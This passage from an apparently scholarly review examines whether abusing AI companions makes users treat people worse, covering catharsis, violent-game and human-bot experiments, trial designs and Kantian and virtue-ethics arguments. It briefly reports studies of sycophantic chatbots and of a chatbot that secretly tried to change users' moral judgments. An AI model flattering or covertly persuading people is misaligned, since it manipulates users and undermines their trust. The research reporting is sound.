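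The result for openly aggressive activities, such as kickboxing or breaking things in a "rage room", was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.05. For punching or kicking an object it was −0.13, based on only seven results and also compatible with no effect. So the review that Bushman co-wrote doesn't support catharsis or show that venting increases anger on average. Bushman's earlier finding also came from students in a laboratory, the conditions in which stirring activities looked worst. The average effect of those activities was +0.33 among students and −0.18 among everyone else, and +0.26 in laboratories and −0.17 in everyday settings.

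The evidence favoring calming down also has weaknesses. The average effect was large when people reported on themselves (−0.68) but small and unreliable when parents, teachers or others reported on them (−0.10). Among people whom researchers had just provoked, it was −0.22, at the edge of statistical significance. Still, calming exercises delivered by a digital device had an effect of −0.40, which suggests a companion could help an angry user more by calming him down than by serving as a target.

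Users may sincerely report that abusing a companion helps them, much as habitual players of violent video games believe the games are cathartic. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects of violent video games?*, a 2021 study, attributes that belief to players mistaking a better mood for a fall in aggressive feelings. A company that asked users whether they felt better after an outburst would measure their mood but learn little about how they treated other people afterward.

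A companion resembles a punching bag in being a safe target that cannot hit back. A user who complains about his manager while insulting Mia is also doing much what Bushman's first group did, and he could keep it up for hours, whereas those students hit the bag for as long as they liked in a single session. The main differences are these:

- **The target may be the cause of the anger.** Searchable found that about half of hostile messages to general chatbots followed a mistake or a misunderstanding by the chatbot. Bushman cites a 1977 review by Geen and Quanty, which concluded that venting can lower bodily arousal if people direct it at whoever provoked them and don't expect retaliation. A companion that annoys its user meets both conditions. The same review concluded that venting does not reduce aggression, so the user might calm down physically without becoming any less likely to lash out.
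- **The user chose to vent.** Only 6% of the men and 1% of the women in Bushman's experiment ranked the punching bag as the activity they most wanted. People who seek out a companion to abuse may get more satisfaction from it, and so may be more likely to repeat it.
- **The user practises the very behaviour at issue.** Punching a bag is unlike insulting a partner, but typing "you're worthless" to a companion that plays a partner is almost the same act. If practice matters at all, it should matter more here.
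- **A companion answers.** It can plead, change the subject, object or help the user calm down, and the conversation can go on for as long as the user likes. None of the bag studies tested how a reply changes what happens next.

The time scale also differs. Bushman measured aggression towards the supposed critic in the same laboratory session. The worry about companions is that months of abusing one might change how a user treats people who did nothing to provoke him.

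### Violent video games

Research on violent games comes closer to that time scale. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that measured young people's exposure to violent games and then their physical aggression three months to four years later. The studies covered more than 17,000 participants, with average ages from 9 to 19. All the estimates adjusted for how aggressive the players were at the start, which removes the simplest form of selection, where more aggressive people choose violent games. Players whose exposure was one standard deviation higher were later about 0.11 standard deviations more aggressive, or 0.08 after adjustment for every other factor the studies had recorded. Hull told Scientific American that the effect was "relatively small" but "not inconsequential".

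Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth …*, reached a different conclusion from much the same literature. Across 28 samples with about 21,000 participants, they found an average correlation of 0.059 between game play and aggression, or about a third of one percent of the variation in aggression. They had said in advance that they would treat any correlation below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link.

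They also gave each study up to six points for good practice, such as using independent ratings of a game's violence instead of the players' own, and publishing the analysis plan beforehand. The effect shrank as the methods improved, and in the better studies it averaged 0.012, which could easily be zero. If violent games cause aggression, careful studies should detect it at least as well as careless ones. The average effect was 0.114 in papers that cited no evidence against their own hypothesis and 0.032 in the rest, which suggests that researchers' expectations influenced the results.

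The two teams' averages, 0.08 and 0.06, are close. The teams disagree about whether such a small number reflects a weak effect or flaws in the studies, and about whether a weak effect would matter. The 0.10 threshold doesn't settle whether it would matter. Drummond and colleagues report that one reviewer of their paper argued for a threshold as low as about 0.04 and another for about 0.2. Their comparison of better and worse studies is stronger evidence, although the 0.012 figure comes from an exploratory analysis.

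Carefully designed individual studies also tend to find no link between violent games and aggression. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, interviewed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, classified their games by official ratings and asked their carers how aggressive they had been in the past month. Those who had played more violent games were no more aggressive. The study collected data only once, so it could not track change over time. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, measured aggression, sexist attitudes, empathy and much else before and after a long, planned period of violent gaming, and found no significant effects. The same design would suit research on AI companions.

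If violent games make aggression a habit, their small effects should add up over time. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies that covered longer periods, which they count as evidence against accumulation. That evidence is weak because accumulation depends on how much people keep playing, and a study that records play once and aggression four years later doesn't measure the play in between. It can only show whether an effect lasts.

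Violent game play is difficult to measure, and researchers still disagree about how to do it. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (2026), Lacko's team defends its decision to score each player by the most violent of up to three games, against a reanalysis by Teng and Bushman. The team had not recorded how long people spent on each game. With users' consent, studies of AI companions could avoid this problem by using chat logs, which record exactly how much abuse a user typed and when.

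Desensitization has somewhat better support than changes in behaviour. Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey (2020), in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force on Violent Media*, found negligible links between violent games and aggressive behaviour, small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger links with desensitization, although they thought poor methods had inflated the effects. *Kill the Enemy* (2025), a review of research on children, describes conflicting laboratory results. Some studies found weaker brain responses to violent images after violent play. Others found no difference in heart rate or sweating between players of violent and non-violent versions of the same game, and a brain-imaging study found no significant loss of empathy. By analogy, Daniel might stop feeling anything when Mia pleads and still treat people as he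 always has.

Playing violent games resembles abusing an AI companion in several respects. People play by choice, often for years, for enjoyment and against characters they know to be fictional. If they can spend thousands of hours killing such characters with little or no effect on how they behave outside the game, that supports the view that people keep the game separate from real life. This is the best available reason to expect that abusing a companion has a small effect on average.

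But a game gives the player a reason for violence, since the enemies usually attack first and the rules reward killing them. A companion is friendly by design, so the user must supply both the motive and the words. A player also presses a button to do something few people will ever have the chance to do, whereas nearly everyone could belittle someone by text on any day. The companion remembers the user and may play his girlfriend for months, so abusing it resembles mistreating a partner far more than shooting enemies in a game does. The two large reviews also followed mainly children and teenagers, and Prescott and colleagues counted only physical aggression. An adult who became colder or more insulting towards a partner would not have shown up in their results.

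These differences mostly suggest that spillover from companions could be larger than from games. Testing this requires experiments with AI itself that can distinguish between the explanations. Selection is compatible with any of the other explanations, since hostile people may be both more likely to abuse a companion and more affected by doing so.

| Mechanism | Predicted result | Observation that would count against it |
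|---|---|---|
| Practice and habit | Repeated abuse of a companion makes users more abusive to people, above all in quarrels like those they had with the companion | Months of abuse produce no increase, even in similar quarrels |
| Desensitization | Users react less to the companion's distress and then less to people's | Users stop reacting to the companion's pleas but respond to people as strongly as before |
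| Learning that abuse has no cost | Users become more abusive to people if the companion submits, and less so if it objects or ends the conversation | The companion's response makes no difference to how users treat people |
| Catharsis | Users are less angry and less aggressive after abusing a companion than after sitting quietly | Users are at least as aggressive as people who only waited |
| Substitution | Outbursts at people become rarer when a companion is available and return when it is not | Outbursts at people stay as frequent, or increase, when a companion is available |
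| Keeping the settings apart | Users treat people the same however much they abuse a companion | Users assigned at random to abuse a companion treat people differently afterwards |
| Selection | Abusive users were already hostile to people before they had a companion, and are no more hostile afterwards | Treatment of people changes when users start or stop abusing a companion, and nothing else in their lives explains it |

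## What experiments show about treatment of people after dealing with an AI

*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) is the closest test of whether people's treatment of a chatbot spills over to other people. The researchers randomly assigned 200 working Americans with supervisory duties to treat ChatGPT in one of four ways, then had them write to a human colleague. Some praised the chatbot and told it to feel proud of its answers, some blamed it and told it to feel ashamed, some expressed anger at it, and some kept a neutral tone.

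All participants worked with ChatGPT on two tasks about a toy company whose product had prompted health complaints. They asked it to draft a public statement, and then to advise whether the company should warn its customers if a warning might ruin the company and eliminate 200 jobs. In each task they sent two follow-up messages asking for a better answer in their assigned tone. They then had five minutes to write an email, without AI, replying to Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had admitted forgetting a critical test before a product release. Two raters who did not know which tone each participant had been assigned scored the emails from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") on several qualities.

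Negative emotion averaged 2.21 after blame and 1.38 after praise. The standard deviations were 1.47 and 0.81, so if the two groups were about the same size, the standardized difference is

d = (2.21 − 1.38) / √((1.47² + 0.81²) / 2) = 0.83 / 1.19 ≈ 0.7.

By convention, that effect is between medium and large. The emails written after blame were also more hostile (2.08 versus 1.21) and expressed more disappointment (2.78 versus 1.61). Most of these averages are near the bottom of the scale, so the typical email was mildly negative at most.

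The reported difference is between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it, so blame may have made people harsher, or praise may equally have made them kinder. Bernays and colleagues report no difference between blame and the neutral tone, the comparison that would show whether hostility does harm. They also report that anger had no effect on the emails, although anger is at least as close to what abusive users express. If practising hostility were enough, the angry group should have written harsher emails too. The blame group had just rehearsed telling someone that their work was not good enough, and may have repeated that criticism a few minutes later when they dealt with a subordinate whose work was not good enough, which would be a much smaller change than becoming crueller.

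The hostility was also brief, at four messages per person, and the researchers had asked for it. People who shame a chatbot on instruction may feel no anger, and they may guess what the email is for. A user who chooses to abuse a companion every evening could be affected more, or could have already learned to keep that behavior separate from how they treat people.

The sample raises further doubts. Two recruits failed an attention check, and the researchers excluded 64 others from the main analysis for not asking ChatGPT for the right kind of statement. They also discarded 19 emails containing the word "oblivious", which they had hidden in white text in the instructions to catch anyone who pasted the instructions into an AI. The email analysis covers 151 emails, but the main analysis covers only 131 people, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also reports a total of 389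 observations, but the 268 from one task and 132 from the other sum to 400.

These slips don't show that the finding is wrong. But about a quarter of the recruits are missing from the email analysis, and excluding people after random assignment can create the differences between groups that the assignment was meant to prevent. For example, people who disliked shaming a chatbot might have been more likely to ignore their instructions, which would have left harsher people in the blame group.

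The groups were also small, with about 38 people each if they were equal. At that size, only a difference of about 0.45 or more can reach statistical significance, even before correcting for comparisons among four groups. A true effect of 0.2 would therefore have either missed significance or appeared more than twice its real size.

### Dealing with a machine instead of a person

Larger experiments suggest that people may treat the next person worse after dealing with a machine, even if they never abused it. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), participants had two and a half minutes to think up a funny photo caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but the researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant,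 Taylor, from 1 to 10.

People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings, by 0.24 standard deviations in a first study of 500 people. In a second study, with 526 people in the analysis, the difference was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the rating and 0.21 when they expected only the researchers to see it. The studies did not involve abuse. Participants were more demanding and less warm towards the supposed AI, but no less polite.

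Tey and colleagues ruled out two explanations. A separate group of 946 people found the captions from both conditions equally funny, so the AI group had not just got used to better jokes. The two groups were also equally inclined to believe that Taylor was human. But because no group wrote captions alone, the result could mean either that working with an AI makes people harsher or that working with a person makes them more generous to the next one. If the second explanation is right, the harm comes from a lack of human contact, and polite users would suffer it as much as abusive ones.

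*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a game played for money. In two experiments, 4,171 participants made 83,411 decisions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates, but mutual cooperation pays both players more than mutual defection. Participants played ten rounds with a pre-programmed partner, which the researchers described as either a robot or another participant, and then ten with a real person.

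Players who had faced a "robot" cooperated less with the real person afterwards. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. For example, a player who would otherwise have cooperated in 60% of rounds would cooperate in about 42% with the first reduction and about 53% with the second.

The second figure is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had faced a robot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was a robot too, which could explain why they cooperated less. The researchers had also paired people who had faced the same kind of partner, so two players who had both had a bad experience could each make the other cooperate less. In the second experiment, they paired people regardless of which kind of partner they had faced, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

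Lower empathy may account for part of the effect. In the second experiment, people who expected to play a robot reported less empathy for their partner before the game began. When Harrell and Traeger controlled for empathy, the odds ratio moved from 0.74 to 0.82, closer to 1, which would mean no effect. They measured empathy but did not vary it experimentally, so some other difference between people could be responsible. The finding is consistent with a meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which found that people behave considerably less generously and helpfully towards artificial partners than towards human ones.

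Defecting against a robot isn't abuse, though exploiting it repeatedly could be a mild form of practice in treating a partner badly. The published odds ratios are a poor test of that idea, because the analysis adjusts for how each participant behaved towards the first partner. If a player gets used to exploiting the robot and then exploits the human, the adjustment attributes part of the later exploitation to the player's own earlier behaviour and leaves it out of the estimated effect of having faced a robot. The adjustment can also bias the estimate, because being paired with a robot changed the behaviour that the analysis holds constant.

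### How the machine behaves and how human it seems

The first partner's strategy had a separate effect. Harrell and Traeger used programs that chose at random as the baseline. Other programs played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the participant's previous move. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating with the next, human partner were 1.93 times as high after tit for tat as after random play, and 1.60 times as high after a partner that always cooperated. The benefit of a cooperative partner faded within about five rounds. People whose first partner had always defected began by cooperating at the usual rate but did so less as the rounds went on, and this effect lasted to the end.

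Participants carried over their strategies about as strongly from supposed robots as from supposed people. A badly behaved machine can therefore make people treat one another worse, at least for a few minutes. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which unfair treatment by an AI made people less willing to punish human wrongdoers who had nothing to do with it. In both cases the machine mistreated people, whereas an abused companion is usually friendly and it is the user who behaves badly.

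In one part of the game, which resembles dealing with a submissive companion, participants took advantage of robots that always cooperated more than they took advantage of supposed people who did the same. But participants cooperated more with the next person after an always-cooperating partner than after a random one. We would expect the opposite if a partner that never retaliates taught people that bad behaviour has no consequences. The central estimate for cooperation was higher still after a partner that played tit for tat, which punishes defection, but the margins of error overlap. This is only weak evidence against the worry that a submissive companion teaches cruelty, because choosing "defect" in a game against a picture of a robot has little in common with telling a partner that she is worthless.

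A machine may also change how people see one another just by seeming to have feelings. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested this in five experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, an article for the news site PsyPost. In the first, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing hot meals with shakes and making workers wear tracking devices.

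Kim and McGill's explanation is that people group an emotionally capable machine with humans. Because they still think it has less of a mind than a person, the comparison lowers their view of people. The second experiment, with 451 participants, supports this. When the researchers described the robot as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, participants who watched it dance saw people as more human, presumably because they no longer grouped the robot with humans. In the third, 651 participants read about one of three programs. Those who read about a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions saw people as less human, but reading about a brilliant medical diagnosis program did not have this effect.

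The last two experiments measured choices with small real stakes. Among 280 people, those who had read about AI's emotional abilities were more likely to pick an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about harsh working conditions at Amazon. Among 331 others, those who read about an emotionally skilled virtual assistant were less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human agents. LSE, Kim's university, announced the research under the title *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, which is strong wording for choices about a gift card and 25 cents. Nobody in the five experiments abused a machine, and the participants Dolan describes only watched or read about one.

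Research on empathy and research on dehumanization have conflicting implications for how human-like a companion should be. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may feel more empathy for more human-like machines, which could reduce the loss of cooperation afterwards. If Kim and McGill are right, a warm and expressive companion could lower a user's regard for people even if the user is always kind to it. Making a companion seem less human would then help, but it might also reduce empathy for the companion and so increase the loss of cooperation. Neither team studied a companion that someone had known for months, so the experiments don't settle which effect would be larger.

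### Habits of speech and who hears them

Parents have worried for years that children who bark orders at Siri or Alexa will talk to people the same way. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested whether speech habits can carry over from a machine to people at all. An animated character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, taught 22 children aged five to ten that saying "bungo" would make it speak faster. A second character, then a parent, then an unfamiliar researcher each slowed their speech without mentioning the word.

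Most of the children carried the habit into other conversations, with 77% using the word with the second character, 68% with their parent in the laboratory and 55% with their parent at home. Only 18%, or four children, used it with the researcher. With their parents, most said it warmly, as a shared joke, rather than in the tone they had used with the machine.

Nobody abused anything in this study either, and a funny nonsense word is very different from an insult. The study was also a single session with no comparison group. But the difference between parents and strangers matters for companions, because if adults also reserve habits picked up from a machine for the people they know best, spillover from abuse would appear first with partners and relatives. Bernays, Tey and Harrell and their colleagues all measured how participants treated a stranger or an imaginary subordinate, so they could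 have missed this effect. Hiniker was cautious about the reassuring side of her result, and acknowledged in a University of Washington article (2021) that talking to such agents might still subtly affect children's tone with other people.

### The gap in the evidence

No trial or long-term study of people who habitually abuse AI companions appears to exist. Gu and colleagues argue that commanding and curt habits may carry over from conversations with AI to conversations with people, but they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from short experiments. It remains unclear how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. Their review draws on the experiments by Tey, Harrell, Kim and their colleagues, so it adds a theory but no separate evidence.

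Several recent studies are related but do not test whether abusing an AI changes how people treat each other. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI systems reply to abuse in 448 conversations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and examined their well-being and contact with people. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) concern chatbots that flatter their users.

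Existing methods could fill this gap. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person a type of conversation and a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. A similar trial could vary how a companion responds to insults.

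The trial also shows why random assignment matters. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and saw less of other people, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. A study comparing heavy and light abusers of companions would have the same problem. Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether the average changes over the four weeks came from the chatbot or from something else, such as the season. They measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not aggression.

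Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and earned $110, plus bonuses for doing the task regularly. They did it on 6.6 days a week on average, and 85% finished the study. More than four-fifths of those who finished also answered a survey four weeks later.

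Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly for the better. This may be only weak support for the same researchers' theory that seeing a mind in an AI makes its effects carry over to people, because some participants may just give higher answers to every question of this kind. Those who saw Replika as more human-like scored no differently on a separate scale of social health, and people who saw more of a mind in the word games also tended to report larger effects from the games.

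The trial relied on self-reports and did not measure abuse. About 78 people finished in each group, so the margin of error on a difference between the groups was about ±0.3 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Tey and colleagues found.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss examples of wrongdoing with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their judgments. Their judgments shifted, and the changes were still present two weeks later in the 47 who came back. Nobody abused the chatbot, and deliberate persuasion is different from a habit the user forms alone. But the study shows that researchers can measure effects that outlast a session. None of the experiments on harshness or cooperation looked for such effects.

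### How many people a study needs

The size of a trial depends on the smallest effect it should be able to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

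| True difference (d) | People needed per group | Comparable result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 | Blame against praise, in the experiment by Bernays and colleagues |
| 0.45 | 79 | The smallest effect that Guingrich and Graziano's trial had a good chance of detecting |
| 0.24 | 278 | Harsher ratings after working with a supposed AI, as found by Tey and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | An effect about as small as those in research on violent games |

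The effect of 0.7 standard deviations comes from a small experiment that compared two opposite treatments and looked at an email written minutes later. Planning a trial around it would be a mistake, because the effect of a private habit on a user's behaviour months afterwards is probably much smaller. A trial with 33 people per group would most likely find nothing, and that result would be almost no evidence about whether companions are safe to abuse. With 1,600 per group, the margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations either way, so a null result would rule out all but very small average effects.

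Measuring people's behaviour before the trial begins reduces the number of participants needed. If the earlier measurement has a correlation of r with the later one, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.6, the trial would need about 1,000 people per group instead of 1,600.

Dropout pushes the number of people a trial must recruit back up. *Living with AI Companions* began with 1,182 people and kept 439, or 37%, for its second survey a year later. At that rate, a trial that needed 1,600 people per group at the end would have to recruit about 4,300 per group. Guingrich and Graziano kept 85% over three weeks with payment and frequent reminders, and at that rate the trial would have to recruit about 1,900 per group. Dropout could also bias the comparison, because people whose relationships are falling apart may be the least likely to answer a final survey.

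### Designing the missing study

A sensible research programme would start with a short laboratory experiment that corrects the design of the one by Bernays and colleagues. Researchers would randomly assign about 280 people to each of three activities: insulting a companion, talking to it civilly, or doing a word puzzle alone. Each participant would then respond to a stranger's mistake. Comparing the other two groups with the puzzle group would show whether insults make people harsher or civil conversation makes them kinder. Asking adults to insult software for ten minutes is no worse than asking students to hit a punching bag, as Bushman did, provided the researchers explain the purpose afterwards.

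That experiment could not show the effects of habitual abuse. Testing them directly would mean assigning people to abuse an AI companion for six months, which an ethics board should refuse to allow. If the spillover hypothesis is true, the researchers would be training people to mistreat their partners, who never agreed to take part. Instructed abuse would also be a poor substitute for abuse that people choose to commit.

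A safer design would recruit adults who already abuse a companion and test changes that should reduce the abuse, so nobody would be asked to do anything worse than they already do. Researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups for six months. The first would keep its companion as it is. The second would use a version that calmly objects to insults and ends the conversation if the insults continue. Researchers would pay the third to stop using the companion for the first three months, then let them return. They would follow all three groups for another six months.

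Both changes should make users treat people better if abusing a companion is practice for mistreating people, and worse if it is a substitute, at least until the paused group gets the companion back. A change only in the paused group would suggest that having the companion matters more than abusing it.

The objecting companion would not stop all the abuse, which makes any effect harder to detect. Suppose ending the abuse completely would change how users treat people by 0.2 standard deviations, but the objections only halve the abuse. The expected difference between the groups is then about 0.1 standard deviations, and the trial needs 1,600 people per group instead of 400. The objections might also annoy or calm users directly, so researchers couldn't assume the drop in abuse caused the whole difference. The group that pauses offers a partial check, since it would stop abusing the companion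 without hearing any objections.

The main outcome should be behaviour towards people, measured by someone other than the user. Two measures would complement each other:

- **Feedback to a stranger.** Every month, participants would review another person's flawed work, write comments and decide how much of a bonus the person gets. Raters who don't know the groups would score the comments, and the researchers would hold back anything cruel.
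- **Reports from someone close.** A partner, relative or housemate would answer a short private questionnaire each week about insults, threats and put-downs. Hiniker and colleagues' results suggest that a habit might show up here and not with strangers.

The second measure creates the most serious ethical problem, because a violent user might punish a partner for an honest answer. Partners would have to consent separately, answer where the participant cannot see, and have a confidential contact for help. The researchers should exclude couples with signs of current violence, even though the results would then not apply to some of the people who cause most concern. An independent board should watch the weekly reports and stop the trial if mistreatment rises in any group. People in the paused group must be free to go back to their companion early if they are distressed. The main analysis would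 still count them in the group they were assigned to, because dropping them would undo the random assignment.

Logs would show how much each person abused the companion, but asking for them in advance could change what people type. Guingrich and Graziano therefore waited until the end of their study to ask for the conversations. If a trial about abuse did the same, the most abusive participants might refuse. As a compromise, researchers could ask at the start for consent to count abusive messages automatically, and at the end for consent to read the text. They would need to check the count against human readers' judgments, and the consent form should rule out using the logs to train models.

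Only a companion company could easily find thousands of abusive users and change how their companions respond. Since the company would have an interest in the result, outside researchers should control the analysis, publish their plan in advance and have the right to publish any findings. The plan should specify which users to compare, such as those who bullied people before the trial and those who did not. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects in two equally large subgroups takes about 6,400 people per group, about four times as many as detecting an average effect of 0.1.

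## Virtue-based and consequentialist arguments about abusing a companion

No trial has tested whether habitually abusing a companion changes how people treat one another. Some philosophers think the abuse can be wrong whatever such a trial found, while others would judge it almost entirely by the result. Most of them wrote about robots, but their arguments mainly concern machines that behave as if they had feelings, as a companion does when it pleads with its user.

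### Kant's argument about cruelty to animals

The indirect-duty argument holds that cruelty to something without moral standing is wrong because it makes a person crueller to people. Immanuel Kant applied it to animals. He believed only rational beings have moral standing, so a man who shoots a dog too old to work does the dog no wrong. But the man damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) explored whether the law might give companion robots limited protection, much as it protects animals from abuse. Darling later extended Kant's reasoning to these robots explicitly.

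Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the argument in steps. With companions in place of robots, it runs:

1. If people regularly abuse companions, they become more likely to treat people badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat people badly.
3. So people ought to avoid abusing companions.

Few would dispute the second premise, as long as stronger reasons can override the duty. The first premise is a causal claim, and the argument fails without it.

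Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, object that the comparison with animals is misleading because animals suffer and robots don't. This misses Kant's version of the argument, in which cruelty to a dog is wrong because it can make someone callous toward people, not because the dog suffers. A dog in pain behaves somewhat like a person in pain, so someone who learns to ignore a dog's pain may learn to ignore a person's.

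Paula Sweeney makes a better version of the objection, which Flattery discusses. People believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but they don't believe this of a robot, so ignoring a robot's cries need not teach anyone to ignore real pain. Flattery replies that moral reactions depend more on what people see than on what they believe. In Darling's workshops, groups played for about 45 minutes with robotic baby dinosaurs called Pleos. When Darling then told each group to destroy its Pleo, every participant refused, although they all knew that the toys felt nothing.

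The workshops support part of the reply, that knowing something is a machine doesn't stop people from feeling sympathy for it. But the first premise also requires that people who repeatedly override this sympathy with machines end up with less of it for people. According to Flattery, no known study had shown that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly, and the experiments described in the previous section tested only brief encounters.

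Some defenders of the argument would act without such evidence. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, argues that ethical laws must require respect for things without moral standing if there is "any chance" that disrespect would affect how humans treat one another. That standard is too low to be useful, because there is also some chance that a user who loses his outlet will mistreat his family. Under the same rule, a company would have to both stop the abuse and allow it.

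*Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) reconstructs two further arguments from Johnson and Verdicchio. They doubt that even violence towards animals reliably leads to violence towards people, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers don't generally become violent at home. They also argue that if cruelty to robots did make people crueller, society could restrict the design of robots instead of the behaviour of their owners. Engineers could make robots less human-like and remove their displays of suffering, which isn't possible with animals.

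John Danaher, who writes the blog, agrees that the comparison with animals adds little here, because only evidence about robots can show what abusing robots does. The point about redesign matters more for companions, whose makers can change how they respond to an insult with a software update. If Mia's pleading is what makes Daniel's abuse feel like abuse of a person, the company that chose the pleading shares responsibility for its effects. Redesign has limits, though, because few people would want a companion with no apparent feelings, even if it might be safe to insult.

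### Abuse as a sign of bad character

Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, asks what an action shows about a person's character, or what sort of character it helps to form. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, uses it to explain how an act against a robot could be wrong even if no person ever suffers as a result. Applied to companions, the argument is roughly this:

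1. A person's character includes what they enjoy and imagine as well as what they do to others.
2. Someone who regularly takes pleasure in acting out cruelty has a cruel disposition.
3. So someone who regularly enjoys acting out cruelty on a companion shows a vice, even if they never treat a person worse.

Sparrow (2020) supports this with imagined cases in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*. In one, a man with two robot butlers is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. In another, someone builds a robot that looks like their former partner and sexually assaults it. Most people will probably find both acts wrong without first asking what either person does next. A close equivalent of the second case would be a user who gives his AI companion his ex-wife's name and photograph, then degrades it every night.

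The second premise is the most open to doubt. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar, whom Sparrow cites as an opponent, argues that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts need not reflect badly on a person's character. A user may also type something vile out of boredom or curiosity, without enjoying cruelty. The premise doesn't cover that user, but his log might look the same as the log of someone who does enjoy it, because logs record only what people type.

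Surveys that could not establish spillover are more useful for Sparrow's argument, which requires only that the abuse reveal something already in the user's character. The link that Pál and colleagues found between bullying people and abusing chatbots suggests that it can. How much it reveals depends on the abuse. Insults were so common among the chatbot users Searchable studied that a single insult is weak evidence of a user's character.

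Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, add that abuse can form a vice as well as show one:

1. Repeating a behaviour strengthens the habits and feelings behind it.
2. People respond to social robots with many of the habits and feelings they bring to other people.
3. So people who repeatedly abuse a social robot strengthen vices that belong to their dealings with people.

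They expect the damage to come mainly through a sense of entitlement. A social robot treats any owner as important and deserving, and obeys without judging or questioning. They suggest that a slave owner might feel accused by the people he enslaved, whereas a robot's owner knows there is nobody to accuse him. On this view, a companion that always takes the user's side could encourage arrogance even in users who never insult it.

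Cappuccio and colleagues argue that habits form largely without deliberation, so Daniel can get used to contempt even though he knows Mia is software. This is their reply to the objection that a sensible adult can tell a machine from a person and behave accordingly. They agree that such good sense, which Aristotle called practical wisdom, matters.

That may be true, but it is another empirical claim, and Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic long-term studies of people and robots are lacking. Anyone who argues that abuse *forms* a vice is predicting a change in the user, even if the change is in his feelings and not yet in his behaviour. Virtue ethicists therefore avoid the dispute over evidence only when they argue that abuse *shows* a vice.

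### Whether kindness to a companion counts

If insulting Mia counts against Daniel, his apology the next day might seem to count in his favour. Sparrow thinks it doesn't. He would criticise someone for cruelty to a robot dog but would not praise someone who patted it every day and took it for walks. He defends this asymmetry as follows:

1. Virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding what one's actions can achieve.
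2. A robot cannot benefit from kindness, and a wise person would know this.
3. Vice does not require practical wisdom.
4. So people can show real cruelty towards a robot, but not real kindness.

Sparrow adds that failure does less to excuse vice than to diminish virtue. A bungled murder attempt is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly inept attempt to help makes people doubt that the helper really cared.

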